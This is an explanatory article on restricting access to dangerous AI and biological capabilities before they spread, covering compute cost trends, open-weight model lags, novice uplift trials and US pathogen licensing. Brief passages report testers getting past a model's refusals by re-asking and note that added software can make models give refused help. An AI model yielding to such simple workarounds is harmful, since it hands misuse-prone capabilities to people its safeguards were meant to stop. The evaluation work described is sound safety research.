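# Restricting Access to a Newly Dangerous Technology Before It Spreads

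## What is a temporary restriction of access, and why does it have an end?

A temporary restriction of access is a policy for the first years of a dangerous technology. While only a few people can use it, a government, company or laboratory checks those people, turns others away, and uses the delay to prepare for the time when almost anyone will have the same ability. The policy comes up mainly in biology and artificial intelligence (AI).

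Suppose someone invents a laboratory technique for making a virus far deadlier than those in nature. At first, only staff with years of training can use it, and only in a specialised laboratory. Then somebody simplifies the steps, the instruments get cheaper, and a supplier starts selling a kit for one of the harder stages. Some years later, a person with basic training can do the whole thing in a garage. Background checks on everyone who applies to work in such laboratories initially cover nearly everyone who could misuse the technique, but by the end they cover hardly any of them.

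The early period is the *access window*, in which the dangerous capability exists but only a small, identifiable group can use it. *Screening* means checking a person, an organisation or an order before granting access, and a *qualified user* is one who has passed checks on identity, record, competence and purpose. *Licensing* adds conditions to the permission. The licensing authority can check whether users meet these conditions, and a user who breaks them can lose the licence. The window closes through *diffusion*, the spread of the capability to more users as it requires less money, skill and equipment. A *lasting safeguard* is a protection that still works after everyone can obtain the capability, such as repaired software or indoor air clean enough that a virus does not travel far through it.

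Deciding who should qualify for access is harder than the definition suggests. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, describes how the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to chosen technology partners in April 2026. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, saw this release as a possible norm for the industry. Models that anyone can download trail the companies' own by about six months, and defenders could use that time to prepare. CEPS added that the difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender.

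### Why the number of users matters

Nuclear weapons have stayed in few hands largely because they are hard to make. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if someone could have made one by arranging a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the easy method and wants to keep it secret. He cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government closes the physics departments, their former students try to guess the reason, and some guess right. Scientists abroad find the method on their own. Seizing the ingredients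 hardly helps, since glass and metal are everywhere. Screening fails in such a world because no scarce skill or material separates the users from everybody else.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, as he defines it, states cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and human motives vary widely. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

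The variety of motives does much of the work. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction and that no punishment would deter them. They are part of what he calls the "apocalyptic residual". How much danger such people pose depends on how many people can use the technology. Write p for their share of the population and N for the number of able users. If the users are a random draw, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the residual is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Put p at one in a million. With ten thousand users, all of them in laboratories, the chance is about 1 per cent. With ten million it is above 99.99 per cent. Now suppose that screening keeps out half of the dangerous people. The laboratory figure falls to about half a per cent, while the figure for the larger group stays above 99. (The user numbers are only illustrative, and laboratory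 staff are not really a random draw: someone who wants to do harm may take the job for the access.)

Bostrom reaches a similar result by different reasoning. He estimates that halving the residual across the whole world might lower the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether a new technology would need one member of the residual to devastate civilisation or many thousands, and the plausible answers range over several orders of magnitude. Halving the residual covers about 0.3 of one order of magnitude, so it helps only if the number needed lies between the residual's original size and half of it.

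Bostrom allows an exception for the early years. Some dangerous technologies would be hard to use when they first appear. For perhaps several years, only people trained in bioscience and working in a particular type of laboratory could use them, so screening applicants more closely could meaningfully lower the risk during that time. In his words, "that reprieve may offer an opportunity to introduce other countermeasures", ones that will still work after the technology has become easy to use and has spread.

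The passage is one paragraph of a long paper, and Bostrom does not rely on it much. He writes that background checks and similar measures protect against special cases, and perhaps only for a while. The only general remedy he finds is far more drastic. It combines near-total surveillance with strong global governance, and he stops short of endorsing it. He also points out that there may be no early years in which to restrict access. A laboratory could publish a result, and within days a blogger could explain how anybody might use it to kill on a large scale. In a footnote, however, he argues that even a one-month delay matters if a technology carries a significant risk every month until defences are in place.

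### A fixed capability gets cheaper

The early years last longer for some technologies than for others. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, gives a reason to expect them to end quickly for AI. She points out that although training the world's best model costs more every year, matching a given level of performance costs less and less once somebody has reached it. In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, she gave the example of GPT-3, a language model that was expensive and cutting-edge when OpenAI built it and is now very easy to recreate.

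A policy can therefore target either the frontier, meaning whatever the best current system can do, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid. Chip export controls show why the difference matters. Training a frontier model may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and a government has some hope of tracking purchases on that scale, but not of stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. Misuse, however, depends on fixed capabilities. A terrorist who wants to make smallpox doesn't need the best model, only one that is good enough to help, and the price of such a model keeps falling.

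Toner explains the consequence by imagining that nuclear technology kept improving, so that a small bomb took less and less uranium at lower and lower enrichment. At first inspectors could do their job easily by watching large stocks of uranium and a few enrichment plants. As the required amount shrank, they would have to watch smaller stocks and more people. Eventually anyone with a big enough plot of land would come under suspicion, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Inspection would intrude on more innocent people and also miss more of the guilty, since nobody can watch every field. AI has developed in this way, though nuclear technology has not. By Toner's account, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

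*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, builds the same mechanism into an economic model. Each actor in it weighs the value of a capability against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having, their number rises further above what the authorities will tolerate, and enforcement takes more work. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy doesn't change. In the model, they collapse only if three conditions hold at once, and governments can influence two of them. Governments can also make controls last longer by choosing forms of enforcement whose cost rises slowly as the number of people to monitor grows. Making access more expensive is less dependable than it looks. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) examines how users respond to such a change, which in some conditions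 speeds up uncontrolled spread.

### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous AI capability is going to spread anyway, Toner argues, it makes sense to use the time before it does. She calls that time the *adaptation buffer*. It runs from when people know the capability is coming to when it is widely available. The buffer can be longer than the access window because it starts with a forecast, whereas the window starts when the capability exists. Suppose researchers can tell a year ahead that models will be able to coach a novice through making a known pathogen, and that only a few companies have such models for the first year they exist. The window is then one year long and the buffer is two.

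There are therefore two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the spread and forecasting the danger earlier. Developers already delay the spread by keeping their newest models private, since comparable open models appear months or years later. Toner supports limited, targeted efforts to lengthen that lag. For earlier forecasts, AI companies run uplift trials, experiments that measure how much a model helps people with the steps towards a biological weapon. The results can give warning before a model is good enough to be dangerous. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving such novices meaningful help. Earlier forecasting doesn't restrict anyone's access, but it helps only if someone acts on the forecast.

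For cybersecurity, Toner suggests acting on it by preparing the operators of critical infrastructure for the attacks they will face, and by building the abilities of the best models into common defensive software before attackers have equivalents. For biology, she lists broad-spectrum vaccines and antivirals, stocks of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring. She says that she is not an expert in either field and that the list is a sketch. The biologist Kevin Esvelt has worked out a fuller programme against pandemics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls measures of this kind societal resilience and says that efforts so far are uneven and largely untested.

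One measure on both lists is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check what their customers want. Screening can still work after AI models that can coach a novice have spread, because the novice still has to order the DNA and the company can refuse. But it doesn't reach people who can make DNA on their own machines, so Bostrom would leave synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. Sytsma similarly advises using the time to guard the inputs that turn an AI capability into actual harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have spread.

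Perhaps no adaptation will be good enough. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, suggested that if amateurs can start pandemics, coping with them may be such a burden that keeping the capability from spreading was always the only real choice. Toner replied that the capability will spread whatever anyone prefers. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to restrict access permanently, but it offers little comfort about the outcome. Toner writes that she does not like our chances if AI advances very fast and several new threats arrive together. A buffer can also end without notice if somebody finds a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

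### Permanent nonproliferation and halts to development

Toner was arguing against *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned that the spread of capable AI hackers and virologists would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. On Toner's reading, they want to keep such models from those actors indefinitely. They propose tracking advanced chips, securing model weights (the trained parameters that make a model work), and using technical measures that stop a model from helping with an attack. A temporary restriction can use all of these tools, but its supporters assume that the capability will eventually spread, and they judge the restriction by what people have built by then.

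The distinction between temporary restriction and permanent control is less clear in practice. When Toner presses people who speak of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two so that defenders can adapt. And if nobody uses a "temporary" restriction to build safeguards, it amounts to an attempt at permanent control, which is doomed according to Toner's argument.

A halt to development would act earlier, by stopping the capability from being created. Bostrom considers a general halt unrealistic and ruinous, although he would give up a few especially dangerous lines of work, such as enriching uranium by laser. Under a temporary restriction, developers keep building. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly distinguishes limits on computing power, which slow the growth of capabilities, from holding finished models back for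 longer, which does not. Holding them back may still slow the spread, because competitors learn from released models. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow so closely. Capabilities keep advancing during the restriction, so a second dangerous one may arrive before defenders have dealt with the first.

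The benefit of a temporary restriction depends on how fast the capability spreads, how well the screening works, and how fast people can build lasting safeguards. The first determines how long the restriction can work, the second how much danger remains during that time, and the third how well protected the world is afterwards. If a capability stays in few hands for two years and the safeguards take five, the world is exposed for three years. Extending the restriction by a year cuts that to two. If nobody can build the safeguards, the exposure never ends. Bostrom calls such a world permanently vulnerable, and he thinks we might have been in that position if nuclear weapons had been easy to make.

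## How fast does a dangerous capability spread?

The length of the access window depends on how the capability gets out. Some routes take years and others take an afternoon.

### Routes out of the first laboratory

A dangerous capability usually spreads slowly when its spread depends on inputs becoming cheaper. As manufacturers improve a machine or material and sell more of it, its price falls until smaller buyers can afford it. In AI, the main input is computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Regulators can track such prices to get some warning that a capability may spread.

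Publication comes with little warning and cannot be undone. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, advances in genetic sequencing have already made recipes for biological agents widely available. AI developers have become more secretive. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. But better training methods still spread when employees change jobs or somebody elsewhere has the same idea.

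Kits and services let customers buy skill they would otherwise have to learn. The Hindustan Times reports that the equipment for assembling and growing proteins and viruses costs a few hundred dollars online. A service can go further and do the experiment for the customer. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into a molecular biology experiment and run the instruments. Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people still built the laboratory, prepared its reagents and dealt with some breakdowns, and that the demonstrations didn't involve living cells. AutoDNA therefore doesn't prove that a novice could do dangerous work this way, but the person requesting the experiment no longer has to be the one with the expertise. A service is easier to restrict than a kit in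 one respect, because its operator sees each request and can refuse it.

AI capabilities spread fastest by copying. A model is a file, and a copy of the file is as capable as the original. Some companies release copies to the public, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and cannot recall them afterwards. Competitors, states or large terrorist groups might also steal a model that its developer meant to keep private. Biology has no exact equivalent, because a stolen protocol still needs someone who can carry it out.

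AI assistance may weaken that protection. A model can explain a procedure and help diagnose what went wrong, which is part of what a trained colleague does. If this help is good enough, biological skills will spread along with AI models.

In biology, most of these routes remove only one obstacle. Cheap equipment is of little use to someone who cannot work out why an experiment failed. How fast a biological capability spreads therefore tends to depend on the remaining obstacle that takes longest to overcome. An AI model does most of its work without relying on its user's skill, so one leaked or published copy can be enough to spread its capabilities.

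### Why matching an old model gets cheaper

Toner's point that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper rests on a 2023 argument by Pilz and colleagues, who adapted earlier work on how much data AI training needs. Hardware determines how many computing operations a dollar buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. As a formula, this is p = f_a(f_h(i)), where p is performance, i is the investment in dollars, f_h is the hardware's conversion of dollars into operations, and f_a is the algorithms' conversion of operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, so the same performance requires a smaller investment.

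Their figures imply that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of roughly 3.6 a year. Computing power per dollar doubles every two years, which cuts the cost by a factor of about 1.4 a year. In image recognition, better algorithms also halved the computing needed every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which cuts it by a further factor of 2.5 a year. Actual costs fell at a similar rate. Training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

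Suppose, then, that the first model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, and that this cost falls threefold every year. After one year a developer can match the model for $33 million, after two years for $11 million, and after four for about $1.2 million. The cost after t years is $100 million divided by 3^t, so a developer with a budget of B dollars has to wait log(100,000,000/B) / log 3 years:

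| Budget | Wait until the developer can afford the capability |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 2.1 years |
| $1 million | 4.2 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years |

A policy that doubled the cost for every developer, rich or poor, would lengthen each of these waits by seven and a half months.

Falling costs also help the leading company. If it keeps spending $100 million on each new model, after four years it will have one that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. Pilz and colleagues call this improvement the *performance effect*, and they call wider access to a fixed capability the *access effect*. They conclude that the biggest spenders will usually discover new dangerous capabilities first and will still be ahead when those capabilities spread. A leading developer could therefore use its newer model to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

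This works less well in some fields. Once models are about as good at a task as is useful, the leader stops gaining and the others catch up. A better model also may not help the defender much, particularly in biology, where a tool that predicts protein structures might not find the cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one. Some biological tools are also cheap to train even when they are new. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computing that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year. If a dangerous capability first appeared in a model that needed so little computing, training costs would provide hardly any access window.

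The cost of running a model matters as well as the cost of training it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses what it describes as the largest collection so far of prices for running benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The decline came from market forces, cheaper hardware and better algorithms.

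In the worked example, a hobbyist with $10,000 waits more than eight years if he has to train the model himself. In practice, he can wait for a company with a large budget to train and publish one, which shortens the wait to months.

### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model runs only on computers its developer controls, so the developer can monitor and ban users. The usual measure of how long a capability stays out of general circulation is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones.

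The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured this lag for hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest tasks need only a technical background, while the hardest typically need ten years or more of cybersecurity experience. AISI then matched each open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind.

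AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into and work through by itself. On a 32-step range that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. This is how AISI arrived at its overall estimate of a four to seven month lag, compared with six to ten months in its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer of them and a model can stall for reasons unrelated to hacking, such as losing track of a long plan.

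It is unclear whether the gap is closing. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI used its own cyber index to estimate the lag at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model (*Open-weight models*). This estimate overlaps with AISI's range for 2025, but the tests differ, so the two figures don't show that the gap is widening either.

The lag is shorter for general ability, though it has grown slightly. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average. The lag is six months on a stricter test, which requires the open model's estimated score to be higher than that of the closed model it is catching up with. Epoch's earlier analysis, for January 2023 to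 October 2025, gave an average of three months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar view of GLM-5.2. It judged that the model probably had the highest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In mid-July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced a larger model, Kimi K3. Aspen Digital reports that British and American testers jointly placed it above GLM-5.2 and well below the newest closed models. For planning, half a year, give or take a few months, seems a reasonable estimate of how long hacking capabilities take to spread.

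When the open model arrives, it is also cheaper. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. An attacker who can pay for one attempt on Opus 4.5 could make more than forty on V4-Pro. Safeguards were little obstacle, since V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally and the testers got past this by asking again.

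The largest downloadable models need several expensive chips to run, so people who can download one may not be able to run it at home. Models small enough for one gaming chip trail further behind the best models. In August 2025 Epoch estimated that a single top gaming chip, at under $2,500, could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier, according to Longterm Wiki's copy of the analysis. Epoch warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

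### How much skill does biology still require?

Biology has no equivalent of a release date, so researchers have tried to judge how many people could already do the work and how hard it would be for others to learn.

In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), Kevin Esvelt wrote that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information they need to cause a pandemic on their own. These people already have the necessary laboratory training. Most of them don't know which virus would start a pandemic, but they could all learn it at once from a single publication. If he is right, the window for restricting access to this capability could close within days of such a paper appearing.

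Others think skill is a stronger barrier. *Tacit knowledge* is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), and Kathleen Vogel, in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), studied past weapons programmes and other laboratory work. They argue that materials and written instructions are far from enough, because results also depend on hands-on experience and on how people work together. The virologist Michael Imperiale told the Hindustan Times that getting a virus from genetic material is not simply a matter of putting a molecule into cells and hoping, and that a textbook alone cannot teach someone why an experiment failed.

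In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reject relying on this barrier for security. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and they and their co-authors draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty.

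This disagreement is partly about what an attacker has to do. A state weapons programme needs large amounts of a reliable product, and such programmes have often failed to make it. A contagious virus multiplies by itself once it is spreading, so past failures of mass production are less relevant to it. But the people who judge the simplest path to be easy have years of practice and may have forgotten what beginners find hard, so experiments with beginners are a better guide.

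### Trials of AI help for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial, which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without help from other people on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials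 from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure. This is no meaningful difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent against 55), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, it was significant (80 per cent against 63). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

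The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but almost everyone failed, which left too few successes to compare. They calculated that the trial had a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Partial progress is more informative, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. AI therefore seems to have helped people get started and get further, but not to finish in the time they had.

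One possible reason the models didn't help more is that some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. The models also often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners couldn't tell. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, and concluded in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that bad advice was frequent and that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, including the correct DNA fragments and assembly method where a mid-2025 model got both wrong.

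How long the barrier will last depends a good deal on why the novices failed. If they lacked hands-on practice, a better chatbot would help only a little. If the chatbot misled them, the next model may remove the obstacle, and the trial's results are already out of date. The transcripts suggest that the chatbot misled them in at least some of the failures, but nobody can tell how many without repeating the trial with current models.

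AI already helped novices a lot with computer-based tasks in 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants came from fields such as English and philosophy and worked both with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single task, either with or without AI. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores.

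The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the fourfold gain took accuracy from about 5 per cent to 17, so the novices still got most questions wrong. The comparison with experts also needs care, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while the novices had ample time. One of the question sets, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks for help with laboratory problems. The Hindustan Times reports that experts averaged 22 per cent on it and novices with AI 28, while the latest models working alone scored 55 to 61. The novices therefore got less from the models than the models could provide. The same models may help more than they did in the trial as people learn to use them, or simply to trust them.

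Earlier trials had found little benefit from using AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant improvement in accuracy on tasks related to making a biological threat. A RAND exercise found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. Both studies used models that are now long out of date. The evidence as a whole suggests that AI gives real help with knowledge and planning, and so far modest help with laboratory work.

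Experts are not good at predicting such results. Before they learned the results of the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, well above the actual figures. One trial author explained why the experiment was worth running in a piece published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialities, yet nobody knew whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is opinion, and from people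 who had just overestimated the trial's results, but it is a reminder that many other obstacles would remain. For instance, Hong and colleagues' participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain their own materials.

### From a benchmark lag to an access window

The access window may well be longer than the lag between open and closed models on benchmarks. Developers tune open models to do well on public benchmarks, and the models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The lag also starts when a closed model comes out, whereas the access window starts when the capability exists. If a company keeps a model to itself for three months before releasing it, a comparison of release dates leaves out the first three months of the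 window.

An average may also hide a jump. AISI notes that two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that it has recorded. The open models in its July analysis had caught up with closed models from February and earlier, so their progress is poor evidence of how soon anyone would match the April models.

Other errors make the window look longer than it is. Testers usually evaluate an open model roughly as released, but its users can keep improving it. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes how extra software around a model can make it more capable and get it to give help it would otherwise refuse. Theft would shorten the window further, possibly to nothing, and would not appear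 in any benchmark.

The lag also delays access only if people can't get the capability from the closed model in the meantime. Often the closed model is on sale to the public, and only the developer's safeguards keep users from the dangerous capability. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting information with potential for misuse from models with safeguards. Where safeguards are that weak, the access window closes when the closed model goes on sale, and the months until an open model catches up add little protection. The developer can then keep the window open only by limiting who can use the model.

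## How are people who work with dangerous biology screened and licensed?

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post from an American supplier, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had made up. The supplier sent them. No law required anyone to check whether he was a real scientist with a reason to want plague. Congress passed a law on such transfers the next year and two stricter ones in 2001 and 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. A presentation to the NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, lists these three laws as the basis of the system that now licenses American laboratories.

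### One worker's path to approval

The United States screens and licenses this work through the Federal Select Agent Program, which its health and agriculture departments run together. The program covers a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins called select agents, including anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. Its latest annual report is for 2024.

A microbiologist who gets a job in a university laboratory that studies plague can't work with the bacteria until the university has registered. To register, the university has to describe the building, the agents it wants to keep, the work it plans and the people who will do it, and inspectors visit before they issue a certificate. This can take years. One of the seven institutions the programme approved in 2024 had applied in 2019. By the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered, more than a third of them universities.

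The university then has to decide that she has a "legitimate need" under the U.S. Code to handle the agent, and it sends her name to the government. She fills in a form and gives her fingerprints. FBI analysts search for her in criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. This step is officially called a security risk assessment, but the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official Resource Manual* defines it as an electronic records check, so the analysts learn nothing about how she behaves at work.

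Screeners look for specific legal grounds for refusal. *18 USC 175b* forbids any "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent. The category includes people convicted of or under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and people whom a court has committed to a mental institution. It also includes most citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. *42 USC 262a* adds people whom a police or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

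Few applicants fail. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about four in every thousand. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one fell under the mental health rule. None was refused for links to terrorism. Four people appealed, and all lost. The number of refusals has stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. The check may still be useful despite the low refusal rate, because people who expect to fail have little reason to apply, and universities have already chosen whom to put forward.

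At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval. A random group that small would probably include no one from Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Plague belongs to Tier 1, the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, which the government began to treat separately under Executive Order 13546 (2010). About half of the registered institutions hold a Tier 1 agent. To work with one, the microbiologist also has to pass the university's own suitability assessment. The university checks her background before she starts and keeps assessing her afterwards, and it must give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, including their own. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, anyone who could get hold of the agent needs approval, even if they never use it. A visitor or repair worker who cannot reach the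 agent doesn't need approval, but an approved person should escort them.

Her approval lasts three years, but the Federal Select Agent Program will revoke it if she becomes a restricted person. The university usually has to renew its own registration every three years too, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. They made 196 inspections in 2024. An institution with serious problems can agree to a supervised plan for fixing them. Otherwise it has 30 days to fix them before it risks having its registration suspended or revoked. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations in 2024. An institution that wants to leave the programme has to prove that it has destroyed its agents or transferred them to another registered laboratory.

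In Britain, workers can generally have access to listed pathogens unless the government objects, whereas American workers need approval first. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a laboratory must notify the Home Office before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen, and the police can demand details of its security and the names of everyone with access. The government can then order the laboratory to exclude someone in the interests of national security or public safety, and that person can appeal to a special commission. Unlike the American rules, the British ones have no fixed list of disqualifying facts, so ministers can act on a wider range of suspicions, but workers have less idea of what would count against them.

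### The anthrax letters

An *insider* is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. The best-known insider case in biology led to the stricter American rules.

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. According to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, the letters infected 22 people and killed five. Another 32,000 took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million.

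The first prominent suspect, a former Army researcher named Steven Hatfill, lived under public suspicion for years before the government cleared him in 2008 and paid him a settlement of about $5.8 million. By then the FBI had turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and had helped examine the letters. Ivins killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone, but his lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

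The case was partly genetic. The spores belonged to a strain called Ames, and a small share of them carried unusual mutations. The FBI collected more than a thousand Ames samples from laboratories and found four of these mutations together in only eight, all of which traced to a single flask in Ivins's care. Investigators used ordinary detective work to rule out the other people who had access to the flask's contents. They also cited entry records showing Ivins in the laboratory late at night in the weeks before the letters were mailed.

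The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. In its 2011 report the council agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain. It found the genetic results consistent with the flask being the source but not proof of it, partly because the same mutations could have arisen separately in another batch. It concluded that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The council did not assess the rest of the evidence, or whether Ivins was guilty.

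This doubt matters less to the argument about licensing than to the case against Ivins. Relatively few laboratories held the Ames strain, so the attacker probably had legitimate access to the spores or got them through somebody who did. If the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed a records check. Ivins had no criminal convictions and had worked for the Army for two decades. He kept his access under the new licensing programme until late 2007, six years after the attacks.

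Ivins's medical records contained warnings that were not in the databases the FBI searches. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts studied the records after his death and reported in 2011 that his long history of mental illness and threatening behaviour should have kept him from working with anthrax. The Army could have obtained these records but did not. The panel had the benefit of hindsight and accepted the FBI's view that he was guilty, so its report probably makes the danger look easier to spot than it was.

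### What a records check misses

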